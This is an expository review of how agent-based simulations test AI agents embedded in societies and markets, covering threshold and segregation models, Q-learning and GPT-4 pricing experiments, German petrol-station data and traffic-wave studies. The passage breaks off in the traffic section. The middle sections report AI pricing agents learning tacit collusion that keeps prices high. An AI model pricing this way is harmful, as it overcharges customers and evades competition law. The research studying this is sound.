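# Simulated Societies, Economies and Ecosystems as Tests of How AI Agents Change the Systems They Join

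## What these simulations are and what it means for a finding to transfer

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents follow their own rules and their interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. Social scientists, economists and ecologists have used such models for decades to study traffic jams, epidemics, stock prices and the settlement of valleys. More recently, researchers have begun to put AI systems inside them: pricing algorithms in simulated markets, self-driving cars on simulated roads, harvesting programs in simulated fisheries, and agents that run on large language models in virtual towns and social networks. They want to study the effects of embedded AI agents, which are AI systems that act inside a social or ecological system and change it by taking part.

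Researchers cannot learn how an AI system will change the system it joins by testing the AI alone. A pricing program may do what its owner wants while the market as a whole gets worse, because the result depends on how competitors and customers respond. A simulation lets researchers watch those responses cheaply and without harming anyone. A finding from the simulation transfers if it also holds in the real system, and most of the difficulty in this field lies in telling whether it does.

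### A crowd of one hundred

One classic model, from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), is small enough to run by hand. In it, 100 people are milling about in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person at 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person at 2, and after 100 steps everyone is rioting.

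If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first man still breaks his window, but nobody joins him because nobody has a threshold of 1. The riot ends with a single rioter, though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd settles where F(r) = r. Where it settles depends on the exact shape of F, and we can infer very little about that shape from the average threshold. As Granovetter points out, a newspaper would wrongly describe the people in the first square as a mob of radicals and those in the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

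The example also shows how much one wrong input can distort a model's forecast. Suppose a researcher surveys the second crowd and gets every threshold right except one, which she records as 1 when it is really 2. Her model predicts 100 rioters, but only one person riots. If her only error were instead to record a 99 as 98, the model would still predict 100 rioters, and the true number would be 98. So she can infer almost nothing about the accuracy of the output from knowing that 99% of the inputs are correct, unless she also knows which threshold is wrong.

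This also happens when the thresholds don't form a neat row. Granovetter drew crowds of 100 at random from a city in which each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. Just over half of those crowds produce at most one rioter. He also tried thresholds on a bell curve centered on 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Slightly above 12.2, nearly everyone riots.

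Some of this fragility may come from the model rather than from crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the original model implausibly has each person act at exactly their threshold. They made the chance of joining rise smoothly, as 1/(1 + e^(m(T−L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already rioting and m sets how sharp the rise is. At their usual setting, m = 0.2, someone whose threshold is ten points above the current level joins with a probability of about 0.12. They also allowed people to drop out. At the critical spread of 12.2, strict thresholds had produced a full riot in about a quarter of the simulated crowds, and the riot fizzled in the rest. When decisions were noisy, practically every crowd of 100 reached a full riot within 25 rounds.

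A little randomness in individuals made the group more predictable, and an assumption that looked like a harmless simplification had produced most of the uncertainty at that point. Neither result is based on measurements of a real crowd. Finding out which of the two models a given square resembles would require observing people there, because further simulation can't settle it.

### Fixed rules, learned rules, language models

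The thresholds came from an older model that needed no computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) wrote out a random line of 70 stars and zeros, representing members of two groups, and supposed that each member wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be from their own group. Anyone dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this demand. In his first run, 26 were dissatisfied at the start. After two rounds everyone was satisfied, and the line had sorted into six solid blocks averaging about 12 members, with 81.5% of neighbours alike. An alternating line of stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone. On a board of 13 by 16 squares, the same demand raised the share of like neighbours from around half to about four-fifths.

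Computers then made larger simulations possible. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, lists what agent-based models have in common: the agents differ from one another, have no central direction, live in an explicit space, interact mostly with neighbours, and have limited information and computing ability. Sugarscape, which Epstein built with Robert Axtell in the 1990s, is among the best known. Its agents walk to the spot with the most sugar in view, eat, burn sugar at their own metabolic rate and die when they run out. A few long-lived agents with sharp eyesight and slow metabolisms build up large stocks, while many have barely enough to survive. MIT Technology Review reported that this unequal distribution appeared in run after run under many variations of the rules.

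In all of these, the researcher writes the rule. The second kind of agent learns its own rule through reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The researcher defines the reward, such as profit or fish landed, and has to work out afterwards what the agent has learned to do. What it learns depends on the other agents it trains with. When several agents learn at once, each is adjusting to opponents that are still changing too.

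The third and newest kind is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with a memory and a set of tools. The residents of the virtual town Smallville were agents of this kind. Instead of writing a decision rule or a reward, the researcher can describe a person or a task in a paragraph, and the model supplies the rest from its training. This makes the agents flexible enough for almost any scenario, but the researcher can't read the decision rule they follow or hold it fixed.

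The three kinds of simulation have the same form. Li and Tao (2026) set it out mathematically for language-model agents in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, and the older models fit it as well. The world starts in some state. In each round, some agents get a turn. Each of them sees part of the state and chooses an action, and a transition rule turns those actions into the next state.

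| Part | Threshold crowd | Checkerboard | Simulated social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Who is rioting so far | Which counter sits on which square | Posts, follower links, each agent's memory |
| Observation | The total number of rioters | The eight surrounding squares | Whatever the feed shows this agent |
| Action | Join or hold back | Stay, or move to a vacant square | Post, reply, follow, do nothing |
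| Transition rule | Add the new rioters to the count | Empty the old square, fill the new one | Publish the posts, update links and feeds |
| Order of moves | Everyone at once | One counter at a time | A timer wakes some agents each round |

Even the lower rows, which look like minor details, can decide the result. One example is what each person sees. In Granovetter's crowd, everyone sees everyone and counts them equally. Suppose instead that friends count double, and that 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting. A man with a threshold of 50% has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting. He counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. When Granovetter and his co-workers added friendships like these to the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, the most common outcome in most of the versions they tried was one rioter.

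Schelling found that the order of moves on his checkerboard changed the particular map a great deal but the general degree of separation very little. We can't assume in advance that the same will hold for language-model agents. Li and Tao warn that scheduling changes what each agent sees before acting, and they want researchers to treat it as part of the model and report how much the results depend on it.

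### Two jobs for a simulated agent

An agent in a simulation can be the AI system under test or a stand-in for a person. To learn how a pricing algorithm affects a market, a researcher can put the actual algorithm in a simulated market, so that only its surroundings are artificial. The simulated shoppers who respond to its prices are stand-ins, and should behave as real shoppers would.

The same language model can stand in for AI agents or for people, and this causes confusion. Suppose a thousand copies of a model argue on a simulated social network and split into hostile camps. This is fairly direct evidence of how a thousand automated accounts might behave on a real network, but it is much weaker evidence of why people polarise, because that also requires a separate argument that the copies decide as people do.

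Each use can go wrong in a different way. The system under test may be deployed with different instructions, tools and safeguards than it had in the experiment, or meet situations that the simulation left out. A model standing in for a person can fail even when the simulated environment is accurate. Li and Tao argue that a model can sound like a voter or a patient while following a decision process that no voter or patient has. A short description of a person is compatible with many decision rules, and the model tends to fill the gap with stereotypes. Readers can't detect this from a convincing transcript, so audits of language-model simulations examine the design of the experiment as well as the conversation.

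Many testbeds contain both AI systems and stand-ins for people, and the errors from each can compound. An AI system that learns among stand-ins may learn to exploit a habit that only the stand-ins have. The system really does behave this way in the simulation, but the behaviour will be useless or harmful among people.

Social scientists and computer scientists also use multi-agent systems for different purposes, which Marks describes as explanation and design respectively. One working example may satisfy an engineer who wants a traffic controller. Someone explaining why a market behaves as it does also has to ask whether other rules would have produced the same behaviour. Studies of embedded AI agents draw on both traditions, and a paper can easily claim to explain a behaviour after showing only that one set of rules produces it.

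### Mechanism, direction, size

A finding can transfer from a simulation to the real system in at least three senses. The mechanism transfers if the process that produced the result in the simulation also operates in the real system. The direction transfers if the AI agent moves the real outcome the same way as the simulated one, for example by raising prices or reducing congestion. The size transfers if the real effect is about as large as the simulated one.

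An archaeological model with no AI in it shows that a simulation can match some features of a real system and miss others. Epstein describes a project on the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until they vanished from it around 1300. The team reconstructed water, drought and potential maize yields for each hectare and year from 800 to 1300. They placed simulated households where the real ones had stood in 800 and let them farm and move by simple rules. The simulated population rose and fell at the right times, including a crash around 1300. But it was generally too large, and some households were still in the valley at the end, when the real Anasazi had left.

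The model does well on the direction of population changes but poorly on population size. Its result on mechanism is partial, but the most interesting of the three. The environment plausibly drove the swings, yet the land could apparently have supported the people who left. Epstein interprets this gap as a sign that institutions or culture contributed to the departure. Another possible explanation is that the model gets the farming wrong, since it overestimates the population throughout.

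Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. A model can get the direction right through the wrong mechanism, in which case it will fail when circumstances change. A mechanism can also be real but too weak to matter. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and the sorting of people by income, and he acknowledged that the individual choices he studied might be only the third most important cause of segregation. The online note *The Schelling Model* (2012) goes further. It praises the model but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America came about. Schelling's checkerboard model shows that mild preferences would be enough to separate people, but only historical evidence can show whether they caused segregation in America.

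How much transfer is needed depends on the decision. A competition authority deciding whether to investigate pricing software can act on a plausible mechanism for harm, but to set a fine in proportion to the harm, it needs to know how large that harm is.

### What gets in the way

Several models usually fit the same facts. For Epstein, a model that generates the observed pattern is only a candidate explanation. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a lifelike fern by starting with the tip, then adding a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how any plant grows. In the checkerboard model, Pancs and Vriend (2003) gave every agent a strict preference for perfect integration, and the agents still ended up segregated. Segregation is therefore compatible with residents who insist on not being outnumbered and with residents who most prefer an even mix. A campaign to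 make residents fonder of mixed streets might help in the first case but would be pointless in the second.

People also adapt. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, object that most simulations with language models hold the task and the environment fixed, whereas people in a real society reshape their surroundings and are reshaped by them. This is a serious problem for studying embedded AI agents. For example, drivers may learn that a self-driving car always yields and start cutting in front of it, but simulated drivers fitted to how people drove before the car arrived will never adapt in this way. Chen and colleagues want open-ended simulations in which agents and environment keep changing each other, and they welcome the unpredictability. Their paper argues for this research programme but doesn't test it. They also somewhat underplay the drawback that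 the further a simulated society moves from anything observed, the less evidence there is to check it against.

Li and Tao consider missing institutions a central fault of current work. The same people can behave differently under another voting rule, moderation policy or recommendation algorithm. If a simulation consists only of agents exchanging messages, the modeller can represent a change in, say, the probability of a tax audit only by adding a sentence to the agents' instructions. Every agent then learns of the change, though a new regulation rarely reaches everyone. One objection is that a simulation full of hard-coded institutions leaves the language models with nothing to do except narrate an outcome the rules have already fixed. Li and Tao accept that this is a danger, but reply that leaving the rules out only hides the assumptions in prompts and scheduling, where they are harder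 to inspect. Their reply seems right, though building in the rules gives the modeller a great deal of extra work.

Population size is another obstacle. Language models are expensive to run, so the simulated society is usually far smaller than the real one; Li and Tao cite a study of news-feed algorithms with 500 agents. In a small population, one rare subgroup or one very well-connected individual can change the result, and differences between runs can look like effects of the intervention. Macy and Evtushenko's noisy crowds show that a small simulation can be misleading about a large group, even when the thresholds are kept in proportion to group size. In groups of 1,000, everyone had joined within ten rounds. In groups of 10, the outcomes were still widely scattered after a hundred rounds, almost as widely as with no noise.

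The last obstacle, which is peculiar to AI, is that a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Li and Tao treat the language model's version, the wording of its prompt and its access to tools as settings of the simulation, like any other. On this view, an experiment with one model tests only one setting, and developers replace their models faster than most field studies can finish. A new model probably changes little if the incentives of the situation would push almost any competent agent the same way, but a result that comes from one model's habit, such as a tendency to accept the first offer, may not hold for the next version. Running the same experiment on several unrelated models is the obvious way to distinguish these two kinds of finding.

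### Accurate enough for what?

No simulation overcomes all of these obstacles, and for many purposes it doesn't have to. A model has operational validity if it is accurate enough for the way its results will be used. *Inverse Generative Social Science*, a methodological essay in the same tradition as Sugarscape, makes the point that a model's success depends on its goal, and that people often confuse explaining with predicting. For example, the checkerboard model is valid for showing that strong separation doesn't require strong prejudice, but not for forecasting segregation in Chicago.

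When a study does claim more than a possibility, the usual first step is calibration, which means setting the model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. Calibration is necessary for any claim about size, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If we know only that all 100 people in the square rioted, thresholds of 0 to 99 fit perfectly, but so does a threshold of 0 for everyone. We can't tell from that observation alone whether there was a chain reaction or whether each person had decided to riot before they came.

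More kinds of observation can tell the two crowds apart. In the chain reaction people join one after another over 100 steps, while in the other crowd they all start at once. Crowds drawn at random from the first city would fizzle out about half the time, and crowds from the second never would. Far fewer wrong models can match the total, the timing and the variation between crowds together. Ecologists made this into a method. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, presented it as a general strategy for building and testing bottom-up models, which until then had no common framework. The modeller collects several patterns that characterise the real system at different scales, then uses them to decide what the model must contain and which versions to reject. *The world is not enough* (2005), a press release from UFZ, the Leipzig research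 centre behind the work, lists financial markets, traffic and town planning as other possible applications.

This method is limited for embedded AI agents because most of the patterns available for matching date from before the agents arrived. If a traffic model reproduces the speeds, gaps between cars and jams of an ordinary motorway, we have some reason to trust it as a model of human drivers. Its predictions about traffic that includes self-driving cars are still untested, and testing them requires measurements from roads where such cars already drive. Similarly, testing a model of a market with AI agents requires measurements from markets where they already operate.

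## Pricing algorithms in simulated markets and at German petrol stations

Pricing is one of the few areas where researchers have both detailed simulations and measurements from a real market after algorithms entered it. Competition authorities worry about tacit collusion, in which rival sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, partly because authorities think people can rarely collude without talking to each other, but two pricing programs might be able to do so more easily.

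In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market, couldn't exchange messages and weren't instructed to cooperate. They learned to charge well above the competitive price, and economists have debated why ever since.

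### Two sellers and a formula

In the baseline market, two firms each sell one product that costs 1 to make. A customer can buy from either firm or from neither, and the share who buy from firm i is

q_i = e^((a_i − p_i)/μ) / (e^((a_1 − p_1)/μ) + e^((a_2 − p_2)/μ) + e^(a_0/μ))

Here p is a firm's price, a is the quality of its product, and a_0 is the appeal of buying nothing. A larger μ means customers see the two products as more different, so fewer of them switch when one gets cheaper. Economists call this logit demand and often use it in empirical work. The baseline has a = 2 for both firms, a_0 = 0 and μ = 0.25, and each firm's profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i.

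If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price, its markup over cost is μ/(1 − q). Each then charges about 1.47 and earns about 0.22. A monopolist that owned both products would gain nothing by taking customers from itself, so its markup is μ/(1 − 2q). It would charge about 1.92 for each product and earn about 0.34 on each. The share of customers who buy anything would fall from 94% to 73%.

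### Learning by trial and error

The programs use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every state it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. The state is the pair of prices from the last period. There are 15 allowed prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92, which makes 225 states and 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total future profit from charging price a in state s. After each period the program updates only the cell it has just used:

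new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × max Q(s′, ·))

In this formula, π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest number in that state's row. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so profit one period later counts for 5% less. The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much weight the latest experience gets.

Suppose both firms have been charging 1.78, and the cell for cutting to 1.60 holds 6.40. The program tries the cut and earns 0.36, which is more than usual. But the cut leads to a state where the best cell holds only 6.20, because the rival tends to respond with a low price there. The new value for the cut is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.38, which is lower than before even though the cut raised profit that period. Many small updates like this can teach a program not to undercut.

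A program also has to try prices that look bad, because some may turn out to be good. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest number in the row. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the program still picks about two-thirds of its prices at random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

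Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment it averaged 85%, so each firm earned about 0.32 instead of 0.22. With three firms it was 64% and with four firms 56%. That is more than one would expect from people, since early laboratory experiments almost never found tacit collusion among four or more human sellers. What hurt collusion most was a competitor that entered and left at random, and even then the gain was only a little under 60%.

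### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two badly trained programs might have failed to learn that undercutting would be more profitable. So the researchers took pairs of programs whose behavior had stabilized and forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then went back to following their learned rules.

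Among pairs that settled on the same price, almost a fifth settled at 1.78. When one firm in such a pair cut its price, the other charged about 1.54 in the next period. We can calculate the profits at each stage from the demand formula if we simplify slightly by assuming that both firms charge 1.54 during the price war.

| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
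| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Typical learned prices | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A undercuts | 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Price war in the next period | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Firm A gained about 0.03 from the cut and lost about 0.07 in the first period of the price war, so a single period of retaliation made the cut unprofitable. Prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues describe this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, which is what economists usually mean by collusion.

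They also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Retaliation does little to deter a program that gives future profits little weight, and when they lowered that weight, δ, to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 points of that could come from rounding the competitive price to the nearest allowed one. Programs with no memory of past prices can't retaliate, and their gains were also modest.

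### Hundreds of thousands of periods

The most practical objection is that learning takes far too long. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair of algorithms needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take about 97 years. No firm would wait that long, or let its software experiment with random prices for even a fraction of that time.

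One reply is that profits start to rise well before the programs settle. Another is that a firm can train its software in a simulation first, as developers do with programs that play board games. Calvano and colleagues tested this by splitting up trained pairs and pairing each program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. So training in advance helps, but collusion doesn't carry over to a new market. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports work in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

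A third reply is that better learning methods can be faster. Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell at a time and treats prices of 1.60 and 1.62 as unrelated. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests more advanced learners in the same market and finds that some runs reach collusive prices much faster, with each program playing a best response to the other. Because this happened in only some runs, the result shows that fast collusion is possible but not that it is typical.

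### Sensitivity to the settings

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and the profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. Other design choices matter more. In a study described in the 2025 survey, Q-learners that kept exploring enough did not collude at all. This is because a rival that sets prices at random won't reward restraint or punish a price cut, so the best response to it can't be collusive. Exploration has to fade before the programs can learn to collude, and in these simulations the researcher decides when it fades.

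The number of allowed prices matters too. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reran the same market with between 15 and 200 prices. Their index, which runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues had reported a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. The different measures don't explain the gap, because an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of a little over a third. The length of training might, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods regardless of how many cells the programs had to fill. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both studies, but the 85% is not a sound estimate for a real market.

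Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that their short-sighted programs priced competitively once they could learn in each period from what every price would have earned, rather than only from the price they had charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored mechanically rather than at random, and they maintain that the collusion is genuine when exploration is random.

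### High prices without punishment

The programs may never have learned to punish a rival for cutting its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs and first confirmed the original findings. Prices were high, the rival's price almost always fell after a forced cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze the programs and ran other tests.

When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits its rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. Both prices then gradually returned to where they had been. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction. In theory, a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, but human cartels aren't known to start price wars because a rival raised its price.

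They then checked all 225 states for each pair. In 89% of pairs, every state eventually led to the same long-run prices. So in those pairs, the return to high prices after a cut, which had looked like forgiveness, would have followed any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs systematically restart cooperation. The two teams largely agree on what the programs do but disagree on whether to call it a strategy.

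The most damaging result for the punishment explanation is that the best possible plan against a frozen rival raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated this plan for each rival, allowing for a series of price changes and the rival's response to each. Calvano and colleagues had put the loss from imperfect play at 0.2% and concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit their programs. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that earlier calculation covered only single departures from the usual prices, after which the program returned to its learned rule, so it missed plans with longer departures. They conclude that the programs keep prices high because neither ever tries the price cuts that would raise its profit.

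Calvano and colleagues have two pieces of evidence on the other side. Profits drop among short-sighted and forgetful programs, and after a small forced cut, both prices fall below the level of the cut before recovering. They think a system simply returning to rest wouldn't undershoot like this, but that argument is weak because a table with 225 arbitrary entries can send prices almost anywhere on the way back. The audit also has gaps. Most of its pairs stopped training after a fixed time, and in the five pairs trained until they were stable, as in the original study, the best plan gained 10.4%. Finding that plan also requires the rival's complete table, which no real seller has.

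The audit seems right that these programs carry no general rule for punishing competitors. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them against a scripted opponent that cooperates until it is undercut and then never cooperates again, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods. Customers pay the high price whichever account is correct, but the difference matters for enforcement. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspect firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, but testing one program alone would miss collusion that exists only between two programs that learned together.

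### What happened at the petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for an effect of pricing algorithms in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the data on to apps and websites. Competitors can therefore see each other's prices almost immediately, as the simulated programs could. Advanced pricing software became widely available to stations in about 2017, and the researchers had prices for every German station from 2016 to 2018.

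The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from pricing behaviour. For each station, they tracked the number of price changes per day, the average size of those changes, and how quickly the station responded to a rival. They then used a statistical test to find the week in which each measure shifted most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if these shifts occurred within four weeks of each other for at least two of the three measures. About 30% of stations met this criterion, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

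A station with a better manager, or with a new housing estate next door, might both buy software and earn more, so comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but should affect margins in no other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. If most of a brand's stations switch at about the same time, headquarters probably pushed or subsidised the change, and that decision has little to do with the circumstances of any one station. However, a brand could have changed its whole pricing strategy at the same time, which would make the instrument invalid. As a check, the researchers used the quality of local broadband instead and found similar though somewhat larger effects.

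After adoption, the margin (the retail price minus the wholesale price) rose by an average of 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%.

| Market, by postcode | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

Margins rose only where two competing stations both used the software, which strongly suggests that it affected competition. If it had just predicted demand or wholesale costs better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too, but their margins didn't rise and their very highest prices fell a little. The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues had put the duopoly figure at 28%. Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, say in their own summary only that adoption "may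 have softened competition".

Margins started to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. From then on, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, while its response to price increases hardly changed. The researchers used speed of response as one of three measures to identify adopters, which explains some of the faster response but can't explain why stations responded faster only to price cuts.

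These findings match the simulations in the direction of the effect, but they are a poor test of its size because nobody had fitted the simulated market to petrol. The simulated programs raised the markup over cost by about two-thirds, from 0.47 to 0.78, and there is no reason to expect the same increase at a petrol station.

It is much harder to say whether the same mechanism operated at the petrol stations, because the researchers never saw the stations' software. The 2025 survey finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. A program with a fixed instruction to match every price cut at once would also discourage undercutting, without learning anything. Economists have also built models in which pricing algorithms raise prices without any collusion. The year's delay does suggest learning, which is how Assad and colleagues interpret it. But at one price change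 an hour, a year contains only 8,760 periods, about a hundredth of what the Q-learners needed. Either the stations' software learned much faster than Q-learning does, or the delay had another cause, such as managers taking a year to trust the software.

### Language models as price setters

A large language model doesn't need to learn a market from scratch, so the objection about training time doesn't apply. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote plans for its next turn, and set a price. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit but didn't tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was also a machine.

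Prices rose well above the competitive level within those 300 periods. How far they rose depended on a few words in the instructions, which came in two versions. Both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that it shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, while the second mentioned risky or aggressive options and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Agents with the first version charged much more and together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would, sometimes at prices above the monopoly level. When asked, these agents also knew that lower prices sell more, so the second version wasn't supplying information they lacked. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

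Because a simulation can be rewound, Fish and colleagues could test whether the agents' written plans affected what they did. They went back to early periods, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the period again. The agent charged about 0.04 more on average, roughly a twentieth of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which could itself have affected the price, but this can't easily explain the whole result because the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

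The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. With the first version of the instructions, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with an agent cutting its own price by about 0.01 in the next period. With the second version, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. The response is far milder than the price wars among the Q-learners, but the comparison is rough because Fish and colleagues measured ordinary play, not the response to a forced cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit is another reason for caution. Their programs also seemed to punish each other, until a test of what happened after a price increase suggested otherwise.

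Fish and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the main results held, so the high prices are not limited to one old model. The results also held when demand was noisy and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Other simulations have found a different form of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce, and divided the markets between them without communicating.

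*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises existing studies for typically pitting identical or nearly identical agents against each other in very simple markets, because real sellers will differ more in their models, instructions, costs and patience. It also notes that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for public data to exist at scale. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing.

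There is somewhat more evidence on AI pricing in general. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that AI pricing jobs have grown more than tenfold since 2010 as a share of all pricing jobs, and that firms adopting AI pricing saw their markups grow faster. But a firm can also raise its markups by predicting demand better, without competing less. Assad and colleagues could separate better prediction from weaker competition because some of the stations they studied had no competitors, but a comparison across whole firms has no equally simple control.

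## Self-driving cars in human traffic, from ring-road model to motorway

Overlapping teams of traffic researchers designed the controlled cars they studied, whereas the economists who studied German petrol stations had never seen the stations' software. The traffic researchers tested the cars among simulated drivers, put one on a test track with about twenty human drivers, and in November 2022 sent a hundred onto a busy motorway near Nashville, Tennessee.

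In these experiments, people steered the cars and software controlled only the speed. The software was meant to calm stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows to a crawl and speeds up again for no visible reason, wasting fuel each time.

### A jam with no bottleneck

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan showed that drivers can create such waves on their own. *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, an article in Plus, describes 22 cars driving around a 230-metre single-lane circuit at a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave formed and travelled backwards around the ring, so that some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. The circuit had no junctions, narrow points or lane changes that could have caused the wave.

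A car-following model explains how this happens. One of the most widely used is the Intelligent Driver Model, which gives each driver's acceleration as

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab)))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is the speed she would choose on an empty road, and s is the gap to the car ahead. Her maximum acceleration is a, and the exponent δ sets how quickly her acceleration falls as she nears v₀. The gap she wants, s*, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance she covers in T seconds, and an extra margin if she is closing in on the car ahead. Δv is her closing speed, and b is the braking she finds comfortable.

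In a line of cars travelling at 5 m/s, with a = 1, b = 1.5, v₀ = 30, δ = 4, s₀ = 2 and T = 1 (in metres and seconds), each driver wants a gap of 7 metres and settles at almost exactly that. If one car suddenly drops to 4 m/s, the desired gap of the driver behind it jumps to about 9 metres and she brakes at 0.67 m/s². But she keeps closing in while she brakes, so for a moment she has to go slower than the car ahead to open the gap again. The driver behind her then faces a bigger slowdown than she did.

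If the first car's speed instead varies between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second in a 25-second cycle, each follower's swing in speed is about 3% larger than that of the car in front under these settings. The swing doubles over about 24 cars, and some 80 cars back, the slowest moments are close to a standstill. The calculation assumes small swings, so it becomes less accurate as they grow. On a closed ring of 22 cars, the wave keeps returning to the same drivers and doubles in size about every 35 seconds.

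If a is 2 instead of 1, every disturbance shrinks as it passes down the line, so modellers who want waves have to choose settings that produce them. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced the model in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* and compared it with several kinds of congestion on German motorways. The model reproduced every kind qualitatively when they varied one parameter near the obstacle. This is decent evidence that the model has the right mechanism, but not that it gets the size of a particular wave right.

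### One controlled car among twenty drivers

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment on a slightly larger ring in the United States, with one car that could control its own speed. They let a stop-and-go wave form and persist for at least 45 seconds, then switched that car to one of three speed-control methods.

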